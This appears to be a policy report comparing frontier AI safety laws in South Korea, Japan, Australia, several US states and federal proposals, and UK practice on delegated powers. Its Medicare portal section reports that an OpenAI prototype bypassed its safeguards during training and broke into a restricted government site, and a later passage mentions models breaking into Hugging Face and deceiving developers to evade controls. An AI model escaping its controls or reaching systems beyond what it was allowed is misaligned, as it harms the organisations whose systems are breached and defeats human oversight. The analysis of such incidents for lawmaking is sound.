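South Korea's AI Basic Act sets safety duties for very large AI models but lets the government decide how large a model must be for the duties to apply. Japan's AI Promotion Act puts hardly any binding duties on developers and gives ministers no power to add them. Australia still has no law for frontier developers, though in November 2026 it promised one after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website.

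### South Korea's Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. It has rules for *high-impact AI*, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in certain areas. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists ten of these areas, including medical devices, nuclear safety, hiring and loans. An eleventh entry lets the government add other areas by presidential decree if they significantly affect life, safety or rights. The government can therefore extend the list without a vote in the National Assembly, but only the Assembly can remove a listed area such as medical devices.

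Article 32 deals with very large models. If training a system took more than a certain amount of computation, the developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The decree set the amount at 10²⁶ operations and calls these systems "high-performance AI". The Stimson Center thinks the new term adds to the confusion, since a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case both sets of duties apply.

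The government can raise or lower the threshold, because Article 32 doesn't set a minimum or maximum or state the threshold's purpose. A president could exempt every current model by raising it a thousandfold, without amending the Act.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, criticises compute thresholds as blunt and favours oversight based on how systems perform. The ministry couldn't fully adopt that approach by decree, because Article 32 itself refers to computation. A small model that proved dangerous would probably stay outside the article until the Assembly amended it.

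The decree also sets out which foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea. This matters because most frontier developers are foreign. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* lists the draft criteria: total revenue of 1 trillion won, AI revenue of 10 billion won (about US$7.5 million), or an average of a million daily users in Korea over three months. A company below all of these could still have safety duties, but the ministry would have nobody in Korea to contact about them.

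### Consultation and the pause on fines

The ministry issued a draft decree on 8 September 2025. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes public briefings and meetings with interested groups planned for the rest of that month. Two days after the formal comment period closed in December, Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry would keep the decree largely as drafted. The formal consultation seems to have changed little, though officials had been hearing from companies and campaigners since September and may already have considered most of the arguments. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, the president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, one day before it took effect.

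The ministry refused requests to suspend the duties altogether, but promised flexible enforcement and a pause on fines. The pause is due to last at least a year, during which the ministry intends to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. A company that ignores the duties is still breaking the law, but it is unlikely to be fined before 2027.

Even without the pause, the fines would hardly worry a frontier developer. The Act caps them at 30 million won (about US$20,000), and the ministry can fine a company for neglecting Article 32 only if the company then disobeys an order to fix the violation. Raising the cap would require a vote in the National Assembly, but the ministry needed only an announcement to pause the fines. By contrast, EU legislators had to amend the AI Act in public to postpone its high-risk duties.

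It is hard to say how many models Article 32 covers. Kumar and Manning expect the number above the compute threshold to grow quickly from two in 2025, but companies often keep their training compute secret. The ministry's draft notice would also narrow or at least complicate the category by adding what Baker Botts describes as risk-based criteria to the threshold. The notice was still unfinished in August, so a developer above the threshold may not have known whether it met the other criteria.

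South Korea's frontier safety duties came after the EU's, which had applied since the previous August, although Korean officials presented theirs as a world first, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Still, South Korea's elected legislature passed its main safety duties before most countries had drafted any. The weak points are the unlimited power over the threshold and the small fines, and the Assembly could fix both with a short amendment.

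### Japan's Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* explains that the Act sets basic policies and principles instead of detailed prohibitions, and has no monetary penalties. Ten of its 28 articles cover a new government headquarters for AI strategy. The Prime Minister leads the headquarters and every cabinet minister is a member, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

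The Act expects companies to use AI actively and cooperate with government policy. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, Article 16 allows the government to give guidance and advice to a company that falls short and, where necessary, to publish its name. The threat of being named could be effective against a bank or carmaker that depends on its reputation in Japan, but it would be less effective against a foreign AI developer that thought the advice was wrong and had few Japanese customers to lose.

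Most of the substance is in documents that the government writes later. Article 18 calls for a national AI plan, and another article calls for guidelines on responsible development and use. But neither can create a legal duty for a developer. Suppose the Prime Minister wanted companies to report any model that escaped from its test environment within seven days. The headquarters could put the deadline in a guideline tomorrow, and a company could decline to follow it. To make it compulsory, the government would have to go back to the Diet. (Laws on privacy, copyright and so on still apply to AI.)

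Japan's choice is closer to Britain's unfulfilled promise of a frontier AI bill than to Canada's Bill C-34, because the Diet has kept the power to write binding safety rules but hasn't used it.

Japan's later documents express more concern about AI risks but are still not binding. The cabinet approved the first plan in December 2025, a few days after the guidelines came out. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that two ministries updated their separate guidelines for business in March 2026, and that enforcement still relies on voluntary measures. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), dated 14 July, describes the risks as "increasingly complex and serious" and mentions AI agents that could find software vulnerabilities and carry out cyberattacks on their own. It calls for "responsible agile governance", which combines legal measures with safeguards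 in the design of AI systems and clearer responsibility within organisations.

The same plan adds a new principle urging everyone to cultivate the spirit of "trying first", and keeps the aim of making Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. It expresses concern that Japan has fallen further behind other countries in using AI and investing in it. It also promises to review government systems, "including those under the AI Act". This may be the most important line for developers, because such a review could lead to a bill.

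Japan produced this second plan less than seven months after the first. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) had a draft dated 19 June, so the last stage took under four weeks. No British or Canadian regulation in this area has moved that quickly, but a non-binding document is much easier to revise.

### Australia drops its guardrails

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, and in November a Senate committee supported the idea. Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) recommended a dedicated AI law with a principles-based definition of high-risk uses and an expandable list of examples, including general-purpose models.

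The government never introduced the law. Its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 abandoned the guardrails and relied on existing laws that aren't specific to AI, as Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan* explains. The plan also promised an AI Safety Institute, with A$30 million and no statutory powers. Experts disagreed about relying on existing laws. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, the AI ethicist Rebecca Johnson compares it to applying road rules to drones, since existing laws cover some of what AI agents do but miss most of the risks. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor, welcomed the plan because she thought AI's uses were so varied that it made sense to look for gaps in existing law first.

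Under Selvadurai's approach, someone has to look for the gaps. Region (2026) reported in February that the government had also scrapped a promised advisory body of AI experts, after spending almost A$200,000 to find members. Ministers tabled their response to the Senate committee in April 2026, more than 16 months after its report.

Australia's policy was changing again by July. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's speech on 15 July as a significant shift, and the government said it would legislate national standards for AI companies and data centres. Both Houses set up a joint committee on AI in August, before the government or the public knew that an AI agent had broken into a government website.

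### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, a prototype OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards during training and entered a restricted part of a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Albanese later said the direct effects were minor. OpenAI said it didn't discover the breach until August, during a check for misaligned behaviour. It emailed a general address at a government agency on 10 September, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which draws on the BBC. Staff checked that inbox only once a day, and the message took several more days to reach the national cyber security centre.

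A seven-day reporting deadline that ran from the breach would have ended before OpenAI knew anything had happened. If it had run from the discovery, OpenAI would have broken the law by sending its email too late, but the government would still have heard nothing until August. A duty to monitor models closely enough to notice a break-in would have made much more difference than cutting the deadline from seven days to one. OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

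A reporting law would also have to say who receives the report. That sounds like an administrative detail, and here it cost several days.

### What Australia has promised

On 10 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate safety and security protections for frontier AI companies and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

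- keep their models secure throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents "rapidly"
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

The government announced what it wanted without publishing a draft bill or a start date. It didn't define a frontier company, so it was unclear whether a particular company would have to comply. The eventual test could use training compute, capability, revenue or something else. The government also didn't specify what counts as an incident, what "rapidly" means, how much access evaluators would get or how large the "significant penalties" would be.

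Ministers have said they will legislate the protections in the Australian AI Standards, although the name suggests technical documents written by engineers. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, expects further details by the end of 2026 and a bill in 2027. The main duties will therefore probably be in an Act, but the sixth duty suggests that somebody will keep writing rules afterwards. The form of those rules matters because either House can normally disallow regulations but might have no say over a technical standard.

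The government based some of its plans on its own agencies' rapid review of the break-in, and accepted all 18 recommendations. One was to consider an offence of failing to prevent harm, for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing it. Ministers published the recommendations but withheld the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. That is understandable if the review describes weaknesses in government websites. Still, it presumably contains some of the best evidence about what went wrong, and MPs may have to vote on the bill without seeing it. The government could show the review to a few MPs in confidence.

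Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the 46 recommendations in the joint committee's final report. They include evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI labs and clear deadlines for reporting incidents. The committee also wants to stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of information it was required to report, though regulators could still investigate independently. This might encourage honest reports, but Parliament should decide how far the protection goes, because a generous version could shield a company from most of the consequences of a serious failure.

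Another proposal, from the committee's early advice in October, is a permanent parliamentary inquiry into AI. It could quickly review new regulations, which would improve scrutiny of whatever the Act leaves for later. Unlike Britain's temporary Commons committees, it would have time to learn the subject.

Australia has passed a separate law on online safety that covers some AI services. Diario Popular's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a las plataformas digitales* (2026) reports that these services must assess and reduce risks to users, and that guidelines from the online safety regulator will be central to deciding which protections are enough. The government needed Greens votes in the Senate, and WFTV's *Australia set to pass a digital duty of care law* reports that the government accepted the party's amendments to raise the maximum fine from A$109 million to 5% of global revenue and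 let users sue. The Greens could bargain over these terms because they were in the bill. Parliament passed it on 25 November, but it takes effect only 12 months after royal assent. The law wasn't designed to stop a model from escaping during training.

### The three countries compared

| | South Korea | Japan | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI safety duties bind frontier developers today? | Managing risks and responding to incidents, above the compute threshold | None with a penalty | None specific to frontier models |
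| What penalties apply? | Fines of up to 30 million won, currently paused | None; the government can advise and name companies | "Significant penalties" promised |
| What can change without a vote? | The compute threshold, extra high-impact areas, the size at which foreign companies need a representative, and reporting deadlines | The plan and guidelines, which don't bind companies | Unknown until there is a bill |
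| Who has had a say on the details? | The public, industry and civil society, on the draft decree | Ministers, who approve the plan | A joint parliamentary committee and its witnesses; consultation on the new duties is still to come |

South Korea lets the executive set the most important number, but it is the only one of the three countries that places specific safety duties on frontier developers today. Japan and Australia have delegated less because they impose fewer requirements. South Korea's legislature has decided more about frontier safety than the other two combined, even though counting delegated powers would make the country look the least democratic of the three.

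### What an incident does to a policy of waiting

Australia abandoned mandatory guardrails, then promised mandatory safeguards just over 11 months later. The Medicare break-in explains only part of this reversal, because Albanese had already changed course in July. But the break-in made it much harder to leave out incident reporting and independent evaluation. Even OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company would support compulsory reporting.

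An Australian law passed in 2027 is unlikely to lead to charges over the incident that prompted it. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly. The Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation.

The guardrails that Australia dropped were mainly about high-risk uses of AI, so they wouldn't necessarily have prevented the break-in. But because no bill based on them was in Parliament by September 2026, Australia had to start with an announcement. If there had been one, legislators could have added a reporting duty to it, much as the EU added its ban on nudification apps to a law already in progress.

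South Korea's ministry could have made its draft seven-day deadline binding without new legislation, although it might first have had to decide whether the Act covers an unreleased prototype. Japan could have investigated, advised OpenAI and publicly named the company. If OpenAI had ignored the advice, Japan would have needed a new law, as Australia does.

Companies also find it awkward to resist legislation for a short period after an incident. If the Australian bill says only that companies must report "rapidly" and leaves the number of days to a later standard, ministers will negotiate that number in 2027 or 2028, when OpenAI may be less apologetic.

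## What do American AI safety laws put in the statute, and who fills in the rest?

California, New York and Illinois have put compute thresholds, reporting deadlines and maximum fines for frontier AI in their statutes. They also require companies to write and follow safety frameworks, but leave them to decide most of what preventing a catastrophe involves. Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI law. If it wants an agency to write some of the rules, recent court decisions mean it should be fairly specific about what the agency can do.

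### From a regulator to company frameworks

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, included a new regulator called the Frontier Model Division. State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, removed the division in August 2024 after objections from industry. A smaller board would still have updated the bill's compute threshold and made rules for auditors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

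Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener intended his next bill, SB 53, to implement their recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

California's SB 53 defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Only *large* frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, need a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally.

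The Act doesn't specify which capabilities are too dangerous or which precautions are enough. A company has to describe how it "approaches" these subjects and then do what it described. If it doesn't, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. This is an improvement on a voluntary policy, but it gives companies a reason to be vague, because promising never to release a model with a particular capability carries more legal risk than promising to "consider" test results.

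Companies can also change their frameworks. Suppose a company has promised not to release any model that can attack a power grid without human help, and its newest model can. The company could weaken the promise and release the model. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day of release, so outsiders might notice. But it would have 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change, and nobody outside the company has a right to see a draft or object. A federal agency that wanted to weaken a regulation would normally have to publish its proposal and take public comments first.

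Schuett and colleagues wanted to combine this kind of freedom with a binding duty to keep risk acceptable. SB 53 imposes no such duty, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, can't reject a framework for being weak.

### The three state laws

New York and Illinois used California's law as a template. The table draws on the AGORA text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

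| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Extra test for large developers | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, registration | All of these, plus a yearly outside audit |
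| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Power to make rules | Only to accept equivalent federal reporting rules | General power to implement the Act, including extra reporting duties | No general power; the agency can accept equivalent federal rules |
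| How definitions change | A state department advises every year; the Legislature decides | The regulator can recommend changes; the Legislature decides | The agency can recommend changes; the General Assembly decides |
| Maximum penalty for most breaches | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later breaches | $1 million, then $3 million for later breaches |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

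The fines are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer that the laws classify as large, whereas the EU can fine a model developer 3% of its revenue. The main penalties also apply only to large developers. A start-up with billions in funding but little revenue could train a frontier model and would have to report a critical incident, but none of the three laws sets a fine for failing to report one.

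The revenue test also limits the damage when the compute threshold goes out of date. Many more models will pass 10²⁶ operations by 2028, but their developers won't need a framework unless they also meet the revenue test. California's technology department must send the Legislature its first advice on updating the definitions by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether a developer could tell before training a model that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could check. The department will do the technical work, but the threshold will stay at 10²⁶ unless the Legislature changes it.

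### What New York's regulator can add

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, adopted most of California's definitions. The legislature's version also let the attorney general go to court to block the release of an unreasonably dangerous model. Miller and colleagues expected that power to be cut back, and the amended Act omits it.

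New York also added an oversight office that California lacks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the new office, within the state's financial regulator, will oversee the law. It can make rules to implement the Act and can consider requiring companies to report or publish more information.

This power could matter because all three states define a critical safety incident narrowly. A developer's loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face apparently didn't injure anyone, so OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in even if all three laws had been in force.

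New York's office could probably require reports of less serious incidents by regulation, while California and Illinois would need new statutes. In this case, New York could fix a mistake sooner because it delegated more.

The office's power to add requirements would be limited. New York's highest court struck down state smoking rules in 1987 and New York City's limit on large sugary drinks in 2014 because officials had made policy choices that belonged to legislators. A regulation requiring extra incident reports would be fairly safe from such a challenge because the Act mentions additional reporting. A regulation requiring outside audits would be much easier to challenge.

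### Illinois's outside audits

Illinois put the audit requirement in its statute, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audits as part of a broader shift from self-reporting to independent verification. Anthropic supported the bill and told Illinois Senate Democrats that it was the first AI lab to do so.

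From January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must see all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The audit report must include:

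- whether the company has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency
- any material departures from those requirements, with the reasons and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority
- the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest

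The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Act guarantees the state only a redacted copy as well, so officials may have trouble judging whether the auditor was right.

The industry's main objection is that such an audit has no settled standards. The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase from financial accounting, where it refers to rules that accountants have developed over decades. Nothing comparable exists for catastrophic AI risk. Two competent auditors could examine the same evidence about a model's ability to help make a biological weapon and disagree about whether the company's precautions were good enough.

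This objection is weaker because the Act mainly has auditors check whether a company followed the Act and its own framework, not whether its model is safe. If a company's framework commits it to testing for biological risks before each release, the auditor can find out whether the company ran the tests, who saw the results and whether anyone overruled the safety team, even without a mature science of AI testing. But a company with a weak framework could follow it and still get a clean report.

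Financial auditing also began before its standards were settled. The US started requiring many companies to publish audited accounts in the 1930s, but American accountants didn't adopt general auditing standards until the late 1940s. In 1938 investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of assets. Its auditors had missed the fraud partly because they weren't expected to check that the stock in its warehouses existed. The scandal led to better standards, so if the US had waited for good standards before requiring any audits, it might have waited much longer.

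Illinois has no one to fill the same role after a bad AI audit. Its emergency management agency can't license auditors or write standards for them. It can only recommend changes to the Act in a yearly report that starts in 2029. It would have been sensible for the legislature to delegate a narrow power to set auditing standards.

### Why the courts push Congress to be specific

The state laws don't depend much on agencies, but a federal law might. Under the *nondelegation doctrine*, Congress can't hand over its lawmaking power and must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is usually easy to pass, and the Supreme Court last used it to strike down a delegation to the executive in 1935. In June 2025 the Court upheld, 6–3, a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission set charges to fund telephone and internet subsidies. It also let the commission use a private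 company to help calculate the charges, because the commission kept control. This part of the ruling is encouraging for AI bills that rely on private auditors.

The *major questions doctrine* is a greater threat to a vague AI law. It requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it makes a decision of great economic or political importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from making power companies shift away from coal under a general power to set emission limits. In February 2026 the Court ruled that a president's emergency power to "regulate" imports didn't include tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough.

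For 40 years courts also generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. The appeals court that struck down the net neutrality rules relied on this decision. Another 2024 ruling lets a company challenge a federal rule up to six years after the rule first harms it, even if the rule is much older. An AI developer founded in 2032 could therefore challenge a 2027 rule until at least 2038.

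Agencies still win cases. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that applied gun laws to some kits for building weapons at home. It also told judges to defer to agencies' technical judgments in environmental reviews. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to define a term. Judges then check that the agency has stayed within that discretion and explained its reasoning.

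Suppose Congress let the Commerce Department make "such rules as are necessary for AI safety", and the department required a licence to train any model above 10²⁷ operations. A developer could challenge the requirement in court with a good chance of winning. It could argue that Congress had never clearly authorised licensing for a major industry, and the judge wouldn't have to defer to the department's view of what "safety" rules include. If the statute itself required the licence, set out the grounds for refusing one and let the department update the threshold to keep covering the most capable models, the developer would lose most of these arguments.

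The courts therefore give Congress a reason to write the important duties itself, but they don't require it to set every number. An older Senate bill, proposed in 2025 by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, goes further than the courts require. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would make testing compulsory for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This would keep Congress in control but could leave an outdated threshold in place for years.

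### The federal proposals of 2026

| Proposal | Who drafted it | When the text became public | Main safety provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | 4 June, as a discussion draft | Outside audits; fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan | July, when they introduced it | Licensed private verifiers; a power to suspend development |
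| Senate negotiations | Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | No agreed text when Reuters reported on the talks in September | A duty to take reasonable precautions; government auditors |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic | Shared privately with lawmakers; Politico reported the contents on 16 October | Registered evaluators; a judge could suspend a model |

OpenAI also published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision.

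Obernolte and Trahan's first draft was 269 pages and covered topics from school curricula to frontier safety. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the draft's transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The two then split the draft and put the frontier safety rules in the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

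The FRONTIER Act delegates more than the state laws do, but within limits. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a "narrow" power for a new under secretary of commerce to make rules through notice and comment. The bill sets 180-day deadlines for three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for company frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers. The minimum requirements would address the biggest weakness of the state laws, which is that a company can comply with a framework that promises almost nothing. The bill also lists loss of control as a critical incident and, at least in the summary, doesn't require that anyone be hurt.

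Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for not writing "a single testing method into statute". Verifiers could compete to develop better methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. Fathom mainly criticises the bill for giving the government too few ways to make companies fix problems early. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development only over an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which leaves a court to decide how soon the harm must be expected for the risk to qualify.

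The Senate negotiators were considering a much more general duty. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that developers might have to show the commerce secretary that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, but Reuters couldn't establish what would count as reasonable. If the statute told the secretary to define the term, judges would probably give the secretary some discretion. Otherwise, courts would decide what it meant case by case, perhaps after something had gone wrong. Punchbowl reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk (2026).

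More than a dozen organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), wrote to senators on 16 September asking that any federal law "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. But earlier in the year, the White House's policy framework had told Congress not to create any new federal body to make AI rules, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. President Trump also suggested in September that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI.

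A federal law might also replace, or *preempt*, the state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed by July, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would block so many state laws. Trahan's office says her bill would move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. Anthropic's draft would override state rules on audits and other matters. Illinois's audit requirement could therefore be preempted before the first audit takes place.

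### Anthropic's test for blocking a model

Anthropic's draft puts the test for blocking a model in the statute. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* explains how it would work:

1. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department assesses the company and its models.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, it must tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
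3. The department can ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.
4. The judge can do so only if the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

This would probably survive a court challenge. Congress would have clearly authorised the government to block a model, so a developer could hardly argue that an agency had invented the power. Companies would know the test in advance, and a hostile administration would have trouble using it to punish a company it disliked.

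Anthropic has reason to worry about that, because the Pentagon banned the company in February 2026, and in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The Center for American Progress points out that the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos model less than two weeks after an executive order had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Without an AI statute, the government acted under a law written for another purpose, with no published test for how dangerous a model had to be. Among federal agencies, Anthropic's draft would let only the Commerce Department suspend a model, and the department would have to persuade a judge first.

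The test may be too hard to meet. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading labs has caused that much damage or widespread deaths. The government could act before a disaster, but only if it convinced a judge that one was imminent. That would be especially difficult before release, when the model had harmed nobody and the company's experts knew the most about it. After *Loper Bright*, the judge also wouldn't have to accept the department's view of what "imminent" means.

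The draft is also narrower than Anthropic's June proposal. Quartz (2026) reported that the proposal named a fourth kind of catastrophic risk, AI speeding up AI development, which is missing from the reported blocking test. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier labs had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Writing the test into the statute would make it harder to correct. If "imminent" excluded nearly every dangerous model, the department couldn't fix that by regulation. Congress would have to pass another law, probably over the objections of the companies that benefited. Anthropic wrote the test, which doesn't make it wrong, but legislators should get advice from people who don't sell models before deciding how many deaths the test should require.

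## Which safety requirements need to be in the Act, and how can the rest be limited?

An AI safety Act needs to set out who has duties, what the duties are, who can stop a dangerous model and what the penalties are. Ministers or a regulator can decide test methods, reporting forms and many of the numbers later. Parliament can limit what they decide, for instance by writing a rule that applies until they replace it, or by letting them tighten a requirement but not relax it.

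### How officials and peers draw the line

The UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025) tells departments that an Act should contain the main aspects of a policy, in enough detail for Parliament to scrutinise them and for the people affected to understand them. It favours Acts for more significant changes so that Parliament can debate them. In one of the guide's examples, Parliament decided in 2013 that same-sex couples could convert a civil partnership into a marriage, and left ministers to decide what information the couples had to supply.

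Departments can ask for delegated powers over technical and administrative matters, and over details that need changing more often than Parliament can reasonably pass Acts. The guide mentions fast-moving technology because technical terms in a statute can soon become useless. But it advises against using regulations for anything central to a bill's effect, or taking a power "just in case".

The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee checks bills against a similar standard. Its report *Democracy Denied?* (2021) argues that the principal aspects of a policy belong in the bill and only the detailed implementation in regulations. The committee judges a power by what any future government could do with it, whatever current ministers say they intend. It thinks skeleton bills are rarely justified, even in an emergency.

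Ministers don't have to take the committee's advice. Governments accepted about 66% of its recommendations, according to an estimate published in 2018, but only about 30% in the 2019–21 session. By 2017 the government had removed a line from its guide saying it usually accepted most or all of them.

The committee heard evidence that a skeleton bill may not save time. Ministers introduced the Childcare Bill soon after the 2015 election, before they had worked out the policy. Dame Elizabeth Gardiner, the government's chief legislative drafter, recalled that the bill "ground to a halt for months" until they had settled the policy and added it to the text.

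New Zealand's Legislation Design and Advisory Committee also wants significant policy and principle in Acts, but it admits that matters between policy and technical detail are hard to place. The EU treaties reserve the "essential" elements of a law for legislators, which leaves the same uncertainty.

One way to sort doubtful cases is to ask whether two people who agreed on all the technical facts could still disagree about the rule. If they could, the rule belongs in the Act. For example, two engineers may agree on how well a test detects dangerous capabilities but disagree about whether a model should have to pass it before being sold. A regulator can decide questions that evidence can settle, such as whether chip records or a formula gives a better estimate of training compute.

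### An exception for electric cars

The Lords committee has occasionally accepted a framework approach. As the Hansard Society explains, the part of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Bill on charging points for electric cars consisted entirely of delegated powers. Ministers argued that charging was so new that they couldn't tell which aspects, if any, would need regulation, and that they might have to act quickly if the market failed. The committee accepted this in its *16th Report* (2018), but asked ministers to define more tightly who the regulations could cover and to constrain some of the powers.

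The same exception is hard to use for basic AI safety duties. In 2018 ministers didn't know whether charging points needed any rules at all, but legislators in 2026 know that frontier models have broken into other organisations' computers, and several legislatures have already agreed on duties such as incident reporting. The Hansard Society does include AI among the fields where a framework bill can occasionally be necessary, and the Scottish Parliament's Delegated Powers and Law Reform Committee accepts such bills for fields that need frequent updates nobody can foresee. But the exception fits better where nobody yet knows what to regulate, such as how AI agents from different companies should identify themselves to one another.

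In the part of the same bill on self-driving cars, ministers added detail because the technology was changing quickly. According to Parallel Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Bill* (2018), the transport minister Baroness Sugg told peers that the field was complex and moving quickly, and that specific wording could give industry and consumers confidence. The same department had used the novelty of charging points as a reason to leave the wording on them open.

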